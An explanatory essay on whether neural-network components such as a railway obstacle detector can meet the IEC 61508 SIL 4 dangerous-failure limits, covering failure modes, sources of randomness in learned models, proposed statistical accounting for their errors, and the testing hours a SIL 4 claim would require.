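# Can Neural Networks Meet SIL 4 Failure Limits?

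## What SIL 4 demands

Functional safety is the part of safety engineering that deals with systems that act to prevent accidents, such as a controller that shuts a valve or a computer that brakes a train. Its general standard is IEC 61508, a seven-part document from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes international standards for electrical and electronic technology. The first edition appeared in 1998 and the current one in 2010. The IEC closed the vote on a third edition of the general part on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and the 61508 Association expects publication early in 2027 (*Standards Development*).

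Engineers who follow IEC 61508 assign each safety function one of four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. A SIL 4 function in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. Neural networks learn their behaviour from examples and make occasional errors that nobody can fully list in advance, so many engineers doubt that a network could meet this limit, or that anyone could show that it had. How justified this doubt is depends on which failures count towards the limit and what evidence an assessor will accept in place of 11,400 years of observation.

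### Two safety functions

A safety function is an action that a system must perform to reach or keep a safe state, in which the hazard is absent. IEC (2022) distinguishes the function's functionality, which is what must happen, from its safety integrity, which is how likely that is to happen when required.

If cooling fails in a chemical reactor whose contents give off heat, pressure builds up and the vessel can burst. A high-pressure trip guards against this. Transmitters measure the pressure, and if it exceeds a limit, a controller closes valves and shuts the reactor down. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses this trip as an example. In its version, the controller acts when two of three transmitters agree, and it must trip within 500 milliseconds. An invalid pressure signal puts the plant into a predefined safe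 state. If the controller loses power, the shutdown valves de-energise, which also leaves the plant safe.

The other example is a driverless train. Sensors at the front scan the track, and if a person, a car or a fallen tree is ahead, the system must brake early enough to stop short of it. The safe state is a stationary train. Conventional signalling keeps trains apart, but it has no general way to detect obstacles such as a fallen tree. Until now drivers have watched for them, and engineers turn to neural networks for this kind of task.

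Reactors and trains can both reach a safe state by stopping, so a designer can arrange for most faults, and most doubts, to end in a shutdown. The shutdown loses production or delays a train. But IEC (2010) notes in its definition of a safe state that, in some situations, a safe state exists only while control continues. An aircraft in flight cannot safely switch off its flight controls.

### Two ways of counting failures

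The standard has two measures of dangerous failure. PFD is the average probability that a safety function fails dangerously when a demand arises, a demand being an occasion on which the function has to act. PFH is the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. Lundteigen reproduces the limits:

| Level | PFD (low-demand mode) | PFH (high-demand or continuous mode) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
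| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

PFD applies where demands occur less than once a year on average. The reactor trip falls under PFD because a well-run reactor may go for years without an overpressure. PFH applies where demands occur more often, or where the function is part of normal operation. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives furnace burner control as an example. A train on an open line will meet something on the track more than once a year, so the obstacle function falls under PFH.

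IEC allows no failure target below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single safety-related system, because it considers these the lowest figures that relatively complex systems can currently achieve. The draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps both limits.

The two SIL 4 ceilings, 10⁻⁴ per demand and 10⁻⁸ per hour, allow nearly the same risk at the border between the modes, which is one demand a year. At that rate, a function that fails once in 10,000 demands causes a hazard once in 10,000 years, while one that fails 10⁻⁸ times an hour causes a hazard about every 11,400 years.

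The two systems differ in how much correct behaviour engineers have to demonstrate. The reactor trip must have fewer than one expected failure in 10,000 demands, and engineers can stage a demand by feeding in a high pressure reading and watching whether the valves close. For the rest of the year, the trip only has to stay idle. If it fires without cause, the plant loses a batch, but PFD excludes this because it is a safe failure. PFH covers every hour in service, and its limit allows the system to fail a smaller share of demands as they become more frequent. Suppose, for illustration, that the train meets an obstacle once in 100 hours. To stay below 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, the system may then miss fewer than one obstacle in a million, which is a hundred times stricter than the SIL 4 limit for the reactor trip. Time also limits testing, because even a large fleet takes a long time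 to accumulate 100 million hours.

### Random and systematic failures

The figures in the table are harder to use because there is more than one kind of failure. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, quote the standard's definition of a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. For example, a pressure transmitter drifts or a solder joint cracks. Nobody knows when a particular joint will fail, but records from thousands of similar joints give a failure rate that can be used in a calculation.

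If hidden dangerous faults occur at a constant rate λ in a single channel (one path from sensor to action), and technicians test the channel every τ hours and repair what they find, the average PFD is roughly λτ/2. With a yearly test, τ is 8,760 hours, so a PFD below 10⁻⁴ requires λ below about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Testing twice as often halves the PFD. Lundteigen adds that more frequent testing shortens the time a fault can go unnoticed but does not make the equipment more reliable.

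IEC's *systematic failure* (2014) defines a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from a certain cause, and that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove. Suppose the people who specified the reactor trip overlooked a side reaction that raises the pressure faster than the valves can close. The trip will pass every yearly test, because the test follows the same specification, but it will fail each time that side reaction occurs, as will every copy of it in other plants. Braking software written for dry rails is a similar case.

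How often that will happen depends on how often the side reaction occurs, and the designers did not know there was one. According to the note to IEC's definition, reproduced in the mailing-list post *Systematic and random error in systems*, the two kinds of failure are treated separately because engineers can predict rates of random hardware failure with reasonable accuracy, but the events that lead to systematic failures are too hard to foresee.

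The standard treats random and systematic failures differently. Engineers calculate a rate for random failures and compare it with the table. They guard against systematic failures by following prescribed methods of specification, design, checking and management, which grow stricter with the level. In the tables that Lundteigen reproduces, measures such as project management and documentation of each development step are mandatory at every level, but their required effectiveness rises from low at SIL 1 and SIL 2 to medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. Automated checking of error-prone parts of the program code has no recommendation at SIL 1 or SIL 2 but is "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and SIL 4, so a developer who leaves it out at those levels must explain why.

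SIL 4 also restricts the hardware layout. By the usual route, a subsystem must survive at least one dangerous hardware fault, however low its calculated failure rate. A complex device such as a programmable controller must survive two, unless more than 99 per cent of its failures are either safe or detected. In practice this means several channels in parallel. Lundteigen explains the rule as a safeguard against calculations that start from optimistic failure rates.

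A SIL is more than a number, so an excellent field record alone does not make a device SIL 4. IEC acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", yet it allows a developer who has met all the requirements to claim that the safety function achieves its target. Because software does not wear out, that claim depends almost entirely on the development methods. These methods require a specification written by people and code that people can review, which is the main reason Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as excluding artificial intelligence.

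### Where SIL 4 is in use

SIL 4 is rare in the process industry. According to Lundteigen, some industries rule it out because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate a function at that level. The example reactor trip is SIL 2. ABB's safety manual for a process-industry controller allows two of its programming languages up to SIL 3 and a third only up to SIL 2.

Plants can do without SIL 4 because they can divide the risk reduction among several layers of protection. A risk analysis starts from a tolerable hazard rate, the highest acceptable rate of a given hazard. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a tank would suffer overpressure once a year without protection, and the tolerable rate is once in 1,000 years. An electronic safety function reduces the rate by a factor of 100 and a mechanical relief valve reduces it by a further factor of 10, and neither comes near SIL 4. The two factors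 can be multiplied only if the layers are independent. A plant that needed a factor of more than 10,000 from one electronic function would normally redesign something or add another layer.

Railways have fewer backup safeguards. If the signalling wrongly shows a clear line to a fast train, there is no equivalent of a relief valve to prevent an accident. Many rail signalling functions are therefore SIL 4, including those of interlockings, which prevent signals and points from setting up conflicting routes, and of the onboard computers that supervise a train's speed.

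Rail also offers evidence on whether the prescribed methods work. The European railway standards count only random failures towards the numerical target and rely on the prescribed methods to control systematic ones. Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, objects that an operator cannot tell the two apart. An operator who does not know of a design fault experiences its effects as random failures, and if these are too frequent the system is unsafe, whether or not the calculation included them. Short therefore estimated the accident rate of SIL 4 equipment in service, counting both kinds of failure. Four types of interlocking and the onboard units of the European train control system had together run for about 7.1 × 10⁸ equipment-hours, with no accident due to an unsafe failure. A cautious estimate that assumes one accident gives a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per equipment-hour.

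That is encouraging, but the limit applies to dangerous failures, most of which do not cause an accident. Short knew first-hand of two or three such failures, one of them during testing before the equipment entered service, and found almost no published data on others. Eight dangerous failures in the fleet Short counted would put the rate above 10⁻⁸. The record makes it plausible that careful conventional engineering achieves something like SIL 4, and it is probably the best public evidence of its kind. However, it covers logic that engineers wrote, and no comparable record exists for logic produced by training.

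### Neural networks and the allowance for one decision

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a program feeds the network examples, such as images of track labeled by whether an obstacle is present, measures how far the output is from the label, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands or millions of times. In inference, the computer multiplies and adds using the trained weights to turn a new image into a score for "obstacle", which the system compares with a threshold. A frozen network is one whose weights no longer change in use. Engineers never write down what distinguishes a person from a shadow, and the distinction is held in the weights in a form that is hard to read.

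The reactor trip does not need a neural network, since comparing a pressure with a limit takes one line of code. A network might be useful there if it could predict a runaway from temperatures and flows before the pressure changes. Nobody has a similarly simple rule for detecting obstacles on a track.

SIL 4 seems out of the question for such a component once the hourly limit becomes an allowance for each decision. A network that processes ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If every wrong decision were a dangerous failure, and errors were independent of one another, the probability of error per decision would have to stay below

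10⁻⁸ / 36,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹³,

or one error in about 3.6 trillion decisions. Developers of image-recognition networks commonly report errors in per cent.

Neither assumption is realistic. Most images show a clear track, where a wrong answer is a false alarm that stops the train. If one obstacle appears in 100 hours and is visible for ten seconds while the train can still brake, only 100 of the 3.6 million decisions in that period can miss it, an average of one per hour. If each miss among them still counted as a dangerous failure, the limit would be 10⁻⁸ per decision, 36,000 times looser than before.

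A single miss need not be dangerous either, because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later. Suppose the train brakes as soon as the network detects the obstacle in any of the 100 images, and suppose for simplicity that even the last image leaves room to stop. A dangerous failure then requires 100 misses in a row. If errors were independent, a network that missed the obstacle in 80 per cent of images would miss it in all 100 with probability 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. At one obstacle every 100 hours, that is about 2 × 10⁻¹² dangerous failures an hour, thousands of times better than SIL 4 requires.

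That result is not credible because it assumes that errors on successive images are independent. Successive images show the same obstacle in the same light from nearly the same angle. A frozen network that fails on a person in grey clothes at dusk will probably fail on the next image too, and perhaps on all 100. If the errors coincide completely, 100 images give no more protection than one, and the network may miss only one obstacle in a million. Braking on any single detection would also cause unnecessary emergency stops, about one every 28 hours if the network raises one false alarm per million images.

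It is therefore better to set the failure limit per obstacle encountered than per image, and that limit depends on how often trains on the line meet obstacles. If a train meets one obstacle an hour, the limit is 10⁻⁸ per encounter. On a well-fenced line, where a train meets one in 10,000 hours of running, the limit is 10⁻⁴, the same as for the reactor trip. For a train in continuous service, one obstacle in 10,000 hours is also about rare enough for the low-demand scale to apply.

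## Where the randomness lies, and whether it rules out a proof

The usual argument against putting a neural network in a SIL 4 function starts from the statistical nature of learning. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Learned components are statistical. They give the most probable answer, which is sometimes wrong.
2. Developers can neither remove all of these errors nor list them.
3. A SIL 4 claim needs a justified upper limit on dangerous failures.
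4. So nobody can justify a SIL 4 claim for a learned component.

According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), functional safety standards do not accommodate software with probabilistic behaviour, so machine learning cannot meet their requirements directly. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom note that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99 per cent accuracy, which they consider far short of the hazard rates behind each SIL. This comparison proves less than it seems to, because accuracy is measured per decision and hazard rates per hour. It does reflect current practice, since railways keep AI out of safety-critical functions.

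Calling a neural network "statistical" can mean that it behaves randomly, or that people can describe its errors only with statistics. Designers can remove most of the random behaviour, but the errors are harder to deal with.

### Five sources of chance

Randomness first enters during training. The program usually starts from random weights and shuffles the examples, which are themselves only a sample of what the developers could have collected. Runs with different seeds (the numbers from which a program generates its random draws) produce networks that err on different images. Developers can make a run repeatable by fixing the seed, the data and the order of the arithmetic. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, and the slime project did this for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A safety assessor doesn't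 need a repeatable run, because once the weights are frozen there is one particular network to judge. But changing the seed can't make up for gaps in the sample, such as having no examples of people in grey clothes at dusk.

Some networks also draw random numbers while computing an output. Language models usually pick each next word at random, according to the probabilities they compute. A network that uses dropout in service randomly switches off some of its units on every pass, and other designs draw new random weights each time. Designers can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable word, keeping every unit on and fixing the weights. An obstacle detector does not need any of it.

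Even then, the same input can give different outputs. An engineer on a safety mailing list described learned failures as deterministic. Ladkin (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, asked how anyone could be sure, given the trillions of rounded calculations involved. Rounding follows fixed rules, but its effect depends on the order of the additions. In ordinary single-precision arithmetic, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1 when worked from left to right. If the computer adds the last two numbers first, rounding removes the 1 and the result is 0. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large networks, split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the split can change from one run to the next.

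The effect can be large. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025) reports that changing only the number and type of GPUs and the batch size (how many requests the computer processes together) shifted a language model's accuracy by up to 9 per cent, even though the model always took the most probable word. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word changes too. A tiny difference could likewise push an obstacle score across the braking threshold if the score lies almost exactly on it.

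Thinking Machines Lab traced most of this variation to batching in September 2025. A server groups requests from different users, and the size of the group determines how the GPU splits its sums. The company rewrote the basic GPU routines so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. According to *DiFR* (2025), such routines give identical results as long as the model, software and device stay the same. *BlockLock* (2026) presents a method with less overhead, which fixes the batch size and the layout of the computation for each installation. ReproFuse, the system in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), fixes the order of every sum so that results also match across different types of GPU.

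These methods slow the computation somewhat. But a train's computer has an easier task than a public server, since it can process one image of fixed size at a time on known hardware. Its designers also have to avoid routines that add numbers in whatever order the parallel units finish. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) mentions a setting in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, that stops the program with an error if an operation has no deterministic version. The effort is worthwhile because it lets engineers replay a recorded failure exactly, and run two computers side by side and treat any difference between their outputs as a hardware fault.

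Hardware faults are another source of randomness. For example, radiation can flip a bit in memory and change a weight. Engineers can't eliminate these faults, but the standard's calculations are designed for this kind of failure, and error-correcting memory and duplicate processors already limit it. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), on the functional safety standard for cars, treats random changes to a neuron's connections during operation as conventional faults of the underlying system, not as faults specific to learning.

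The last source of randomness is the world, which determines what the camera sees. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a network that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94 per cent accuracy. Another reverses the mix and measures 86 per cent. At the actual ratio in Germany, about three dogs to four cats, accuracy is 90.7 per cent. The network is the same in all three cases and need not contain any randomness.

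### An ordinary function that still makes errors

With its weights frozen, its random draws off and its arithmetic in a fixed order, a network is an ordinary mathematical function. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, spells out what follows. If the network f gives a wrong answer for an image x, it will give the same wrong answer whenever x recurs. A probability comes in only because nobody knows which image will be next:

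probability of failure = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs. Chance enters only through Pr(x), the probability that input x occurs. The term 1_f(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right.

So the first premise holds for training and for how people measure a network, but not for a frozen network in operation. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) overlooks this difference when it calls all machine-learning models "stochastic by nature" and concludes that random errors affect them.

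The second premise, that errors remain and nobody can list them, is much stronger. Kaindl and Kramer (2020) point out in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* that learning is inductive. It draws a general rule from a limited number of examples, and the rule can be false even if every example is true. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds that the data are in effect the component's specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Gaps in the data can also teach a network the wrong rule. The report describes one that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. Unlike most bugs in conventional software, such an error can't be fixed by correcting a line of code.

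For cameras on an open railway line, the premise is true. But a SIL does not require error-free components, and conventional software has errors too. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, describes a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of running. A hundred such faults together cause one failure in 50 years, a tenth as many as a single fault that causes a failure every five years. The total frequency of failure is what matters, and it is possible to put an upper limit on it without listing every fault.

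SIL 4 limits dangerous failures to an average of one in 11,400 years, so even Adams's rare faults are a concern. A single fault that causes a failure once every 5,000 years on average would exceed that limit if all those failures were dangerous.

### Charging the errors to the random-failure budget

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, accept that the errors will remain and propose to count them as random failures. Braband works at Siemens Mobility, which makes trains and signalling, and Schäbe at the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They treat a neural network as a statistical model fitted to data, like a straight line fitted to points but with far more adjustable numbers. An assessor would first check whether the model suits the problem. Its remaining probability of error would then count towards the standard's limit on random dangerous failures,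 leaving less of that limit for hardware failures.

Their example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured number X. To give the labels a meaning, let "left" be an occupied track and "right" a clear one. In each group, X follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), with mean m_L and standard deviation σ_L for the left group and m_R and σ_R for the right. The classifier answers "left" if X is at or below a threshold z and "right" if X is above it. Its two error probabilities are

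α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L)/σ_L)

β = Φ((z − m_R)/σ_R)

where Φ(u) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies less than u standard deviations above its mean. The dangerous error is α, the chance of reporting an occupied track as clear, and β is the chance of a false alarm. If the means and standard deviations are known, the designer can make α as small as desired by raising z, at the price of more false alarms.

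In practice the classifier has to learn these values from examples, so they are uncertain. Braband and Schäbe therefore replace each estimate with a pessimistic bound. With n examples of occupied track, an estimated mean m and an estimated standard deviation s, the bounds that matter for α are

mean: m + t · s/√n

standard deviation: s · √((n − 1)/χ²)

where t and χ² come from standard statistical tables. The designer chooses them so that each bound has only a small probability γ of being wrong. Since two bounds enter the calculation, the total charge to the budget is α + 2γ.

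For SIL 1, the permitted probability of failure on demand is 0.1. Braband and Schäbe give half of that to the hardware and half to the classifier, and divide the classifier's 0.05 into α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. They leave SIL 4 as an exercise. Dividing its limit of 10⁻⁴ in the same proportions gives α = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and γ = 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. The threshold then has to lie this many standard deviations above the mean for occupied track:

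| Level | Values known | Learned from 10,000 examples | Learned from 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1.96 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| SIL 4 | 4.06 | 4.22 | 6.12 |

Suppose the two groups have equal spread and their means are six standard deviations apart. At SIL 4, the classifier would raise a false alarm on about 2.6 per cent of clear tracks if the means and spread were known, and on about 3.8 per cent if it had to learn them from 10,000 examples. With only 100 examples, it would stop the train on more than half of clear tracks. Having to learn from data makes the classifier less useful, but in this example it does not prevent a SIL 4 claim.

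A sample of 100 examples can support a claim about errors rarer than one in 10,000 only because the calculation assumes that the bell curve is the right shape far beyond any example in the sample. Suppose that one obstacle in 1,000 is of a different kind, such as a fallen tree that looks like the embankment behind it, and that the classifier always misses this kind. The miss rate is then at least 10⁻³, or 20 times the classifier's whole allowance, yet a sample of 100 would have a 90 per cent chance of containing no such obstacle.

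Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the true model is known. By a mathematical theorem, a large enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. But this guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Braband and Schäbe end by challenging other researchers with a problem in two dimensions, whereas a camera image has millions. Given points that belong to two classes, and no knowledge of the process that produced them, under what checkable assumptions could anyone make a safety argument that meets a recognised standard?

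### Whether a learned error has a rate

Many safety engineers would object to the proposal whatever the numbers, because they consider a network's errors systematic and so would not count them against the budget for random failures. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) notes that IEC 61508 generally assumes software faults to be systematic, and likens a biased dataset to a classical software bug. On this view, a network that misses people in grey clothes has a design fault, which its developers should prevent or remove rather than assign a failure rate.

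Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021), who work for German occupational safety bodies, disagree. In *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence*, they argue that the old rule that hardware fails randomly and software fails systematically no longer holds for most machine learning. Their example is a system that keeps learning in service, so it does not settle whether the rule holds for a frozen network.

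Aviation has had the same dispute. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) told a safety mailing list that the committees drafting guidance for aircraft had come to disagree over whether learned models have failure rates, with opinion divided as it had been over conventional software. Europe's aviation regulator accepted failure rates for learned models, which Pai thought contradicted its position on other software.

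The disagreement is about as old as the study of software reliability. In *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019), a pioneer of the field recalls experts who held that software fails deterministically because its faults come from human error. The pioneer answered that most programs have so many possible inputs that engineers can treat failures as random. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) gives conditions for treating them this way, including that failures are rare and independent of one another.

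This answer works for networks too. Suppose a frozen network always misses one particular kind of obstacle and makes no other dangerous error. If trains on a certain line meet that obstacle once in 200 million hours, the network's dangerous failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is within the SIL 4 limit. On a line where trains meet it once in two million hours, the same network's rate is 50 times the limit. The failure has a systematic cause but still has a rate. That rate depends on both the network and its operating domain, so a figure from one line may be worthless on another.

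Calling the errors random is dangerous if engineers then treat them like failures from wear. Two pressure transmitters seldom fail in the same week, so adding a second one helps a lot, but two copies of a frozen network miss the same obstacles. If each copy misses one obstacle in 100, multiplying the probabilities gives one in 10,000, but the pair still misses one in 100.

Repeated images from a single camera raise the same difficulty. Pai's 2025 paper considers a network that detects no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. It must not overlook a sign in more than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. If the network misses the sign in one image out of ten, and the misses are independent, the system overlooks about 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the signs, which is within the target. If the misses always coincide, it overlooks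 one sign in ten. Pai acknowledges the dependence and uses the calculation only to set requirements, so developers must then test the system on real image sequences.

Braband and Schäbe's accounting is reasonable with this correction. A network's errors can count toward the failure budget as long as the analyst assumes every copy of the network shares them and ties them to a stated operating domain.

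The third premise, that SIL 4 needs a justified limit, also needs some qualification. For conventional software, IEC 61508 accepts prescribed methods in place of a calculated failure probability. For learned components, Kaindl and Kramer would like to require a limit on the error probability that feeds into the risk analysis, and they think the resulting safety case could be better than the usual one for conventional software. They concede that the limits theorists can currently derive for deep networks are orders of magnitude away from measured errors. Testing is the other way to get such a limit, but at SIL 4 it takes an enormous number of failure-free hours.

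### A random program that could meet the limit

A component can rely on chance and still have a strict limit on its failures, so chance alone doesn't establish the argument's conclusion. For example, encryption software commonly finds the large prime numbers it needs with the Miller–Rabin test, which relies on random draws but has a strict limit on its failures.

To test an odd number n, the program draws a random number a between 1 and n − 1. It writes n − 1 as 2ˢ · d, where d is odd, and raises a to the powers d, 2d, 4d and so on up to 2ˢ⁻¹ · d, keeping only the remainder after division by n. The number n passes if the first remainder is 1 or any remainder is n − 1. Every prime passes, so a number that fails is certainly composite (not prime). A composite number can also pass, but mathematicians have proved that it does so for at most a quarter of the possible values of a. For example,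 9 passes when a is 1 or 8 and fails for the other six values.

The program then repeats the test with fresh random draws. A composite number passes 20 independent rounds with probability at most (1/4)²⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³. A safety function that relied on one 20-round test every second would wrongly accept a composite number at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ times an hour. That is a third of the SIL 4 limit, and it holds even if every input is one of the composites most likely to pass. Engineers would still have to show that the code is correct, that the random-number generator works and that hardware failures stay within the remaining two thirds of the limit.

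This program is more random than a frozen network, and its randomness makes the proof possible. It also has an exact specification, since arithmetic defines which numbers are prime. Nobody has a comparable definition of "person on the track" in terms of pixels, so developers rely on labelled images. The limit of one quarter also applies to every composite number separately, whereas a network's measured error rate is an average over many images and can be low even if the network always fails on some of them.

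Suppose a detector misses a quarter of all obstacles. If it had an independent one-in-four chance of missing any obstacle at each look, 20 looks would reach the same error limit as the primality test, but if it always misses the same quarter of obstacles, more looks do not help. Showing the detector each obstacle once would not reveal which kind it is. Designers could make its answers vary from look to look by adding random draws, for instance with dropout. But to reach the same limit, they would have to prove that, for every obstacle the train could meet, the detector finds it on at least three quarters of the possible draws.

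## How much testing a SIL 4 claim would take

No theorem bounds how often an obstacle detector fails, as one does for the primality test, so the most direct way to find a bound is to run the detector for a long time and count its failures. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) notes that the IEC highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, while recognising that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

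### Hours and demands without a failure

Suppose a system fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour, whatever happened before. The probability that it runs for t hours without a dangerous failure is

e^(−λt)

To rule out a given rate with 95 per cent confidence, testers choose t so that a system with that rate would get through the test only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ

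The SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour would take 3 × 10⁸ hours of testing, or about 34,000 years for a single unit. For 99 per cent confidence, it would take 4.6 × 10⁸ hours, or about 52,500 years. Testing several units in parallel shortens the time. A thousand trains that each run 5,000 hours a year would need 60 years to reach 3 × 10⁸ hours, and 10,000 trains would need six.

For a low-demand function with a PFD of p, the probability of handling n demands without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05, for 95 per cent confidence, with p = 10⁻⁴ gives about 30,000 demands, and 99 per cent confidence takes about 46,000. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the same SIL 4 figures for both modes. The figures in an annex of IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, are ten times as high, at 300,000 demands or 3 × 10⁹ hours for 95 per cent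 confidence. This is because the annex uses the lower limit of each band in the SIL table, whereas a system only has to be below the upper limit to qualify for SIL 4.

Testing the reactor trip on 30,000 demands is feasible. At one simulated pressure rise a minute, the test takes three weeks. On the well-fenced railway line, where a train meets one obstacle in 10,000 hours, the detector has the same limit of 10⁻⁴ per encounter, so it also needs 30,000 test encounters. On a line with one obstacle every 100 hours, the limit is 10⁻⁶ and the test takes three million encounters.

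Staging the obstacles saves time because the detector cannot miss anything on the empty track between them. If testers waited for real obstacles, both railway tests would take 3 × 10⁸ hours of running (30,000 × 10,000 and 3,000,000 × 100). The saving therefore depends on how well staged obstacles represent real ones.

### What one failure costs

A failure during the test makes it longer. The probability of at most one failure in t hours is e^(−λt)(1 + λt), which falls to 0.05 when λt is about 4.74. The same calculation for other numbers of failures gives these totals for SIL 4:

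| Dangerous failures seen | Hours, 95% confidence | Hours, 99% confidence | Demands, 95% | Demands, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 × 10⁸ | 6.6 × 10⁸ | 47,000 | 66,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 × 10⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁸ | 63,000 | 84,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 × 10⁸ | 13.1 × 10⁸ | 105,000 | 131,000 |

If the test stops at 3 × 10⁸ hours with one failure, it supports a limit of only 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which falls in the SIL 3 range. Testers also have to decide in advance how many failures they will allow. If they plan for none and extend the test to 4.7 × 10⁸ hours only when a failure occurs, a system exactly at the SIL 4 limit will pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

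To be likely to pass the test, a system must be much more reliable than SIL 4 requires. For a 90 per cent chance of completing 3 × 10⁸ hours without failure, its failure rate must be no more than 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, nearly 30 times lower than the SIL 4 limit.

The table applies only if nobody changes the system after a failure, because the count of test hours starts again from zero after a fix. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that ran for 10,000 hours without failing with one that failed ten times in 10,000 hours and had each defect fixed. Neither program has a known defect at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect more failures from the second.

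### Limits that apply to all complex software

These figures were a problem for software long before anyone proposed neural networks for safety functions. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered aircraft systems with a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. Testing such a system until it failed once would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

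They also examined whether developers could extrapolate from how a program improves as they remove its bugs. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. A neural network might not even follow such a trend, because retraining adjusts many weights at once and can introduce errors on images that the old version got right.

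Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely. If testers can try each input in a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second still needs 1.14 million years of testing, but one that receives an input once a day needs 1.3 years, and once a month, 16 days. This is the same saving as with the reactor trip. They warned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

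Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also considered other evidence, including redundancy and good engineering practice. They concluded that even all the evidence combined would fall short of what some applications required, often by several orders of magnitude. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they stood by this conclusion but said other writers had wrongly credited them with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can do. Computers had since become fast enough to simulate very long tests. That left more doubt about the test equipment and about the oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct.

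Software can be more reliable than testing can demonstrate. *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) illustrates this with airliners. If each of 100 critical systems on board failed catastrophically 10⁻⁴ times an hour, roughly the best rate that testing is often said to support, the world's airliners would have about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. They had about 40 accidents a year from all causes. A neural network might likewise be far more reliable than its test record can show, but an assessor has to judge it before it enters service.

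Conventional software can avoid such tests by following prescribed methods, but those methods do not fit a neural network well, so the argument for a network has to rely more on test results. Judging whether an output is correct is also less reliable. Engineers can calculate whether a pressure trip should have fired, but people have to decide whether an image contains an obstacle. Ladkin's conditions for a valid test include perfect detection of failures, yet if the people labelling the images miss the same dim figure as the network, the test will record a success.

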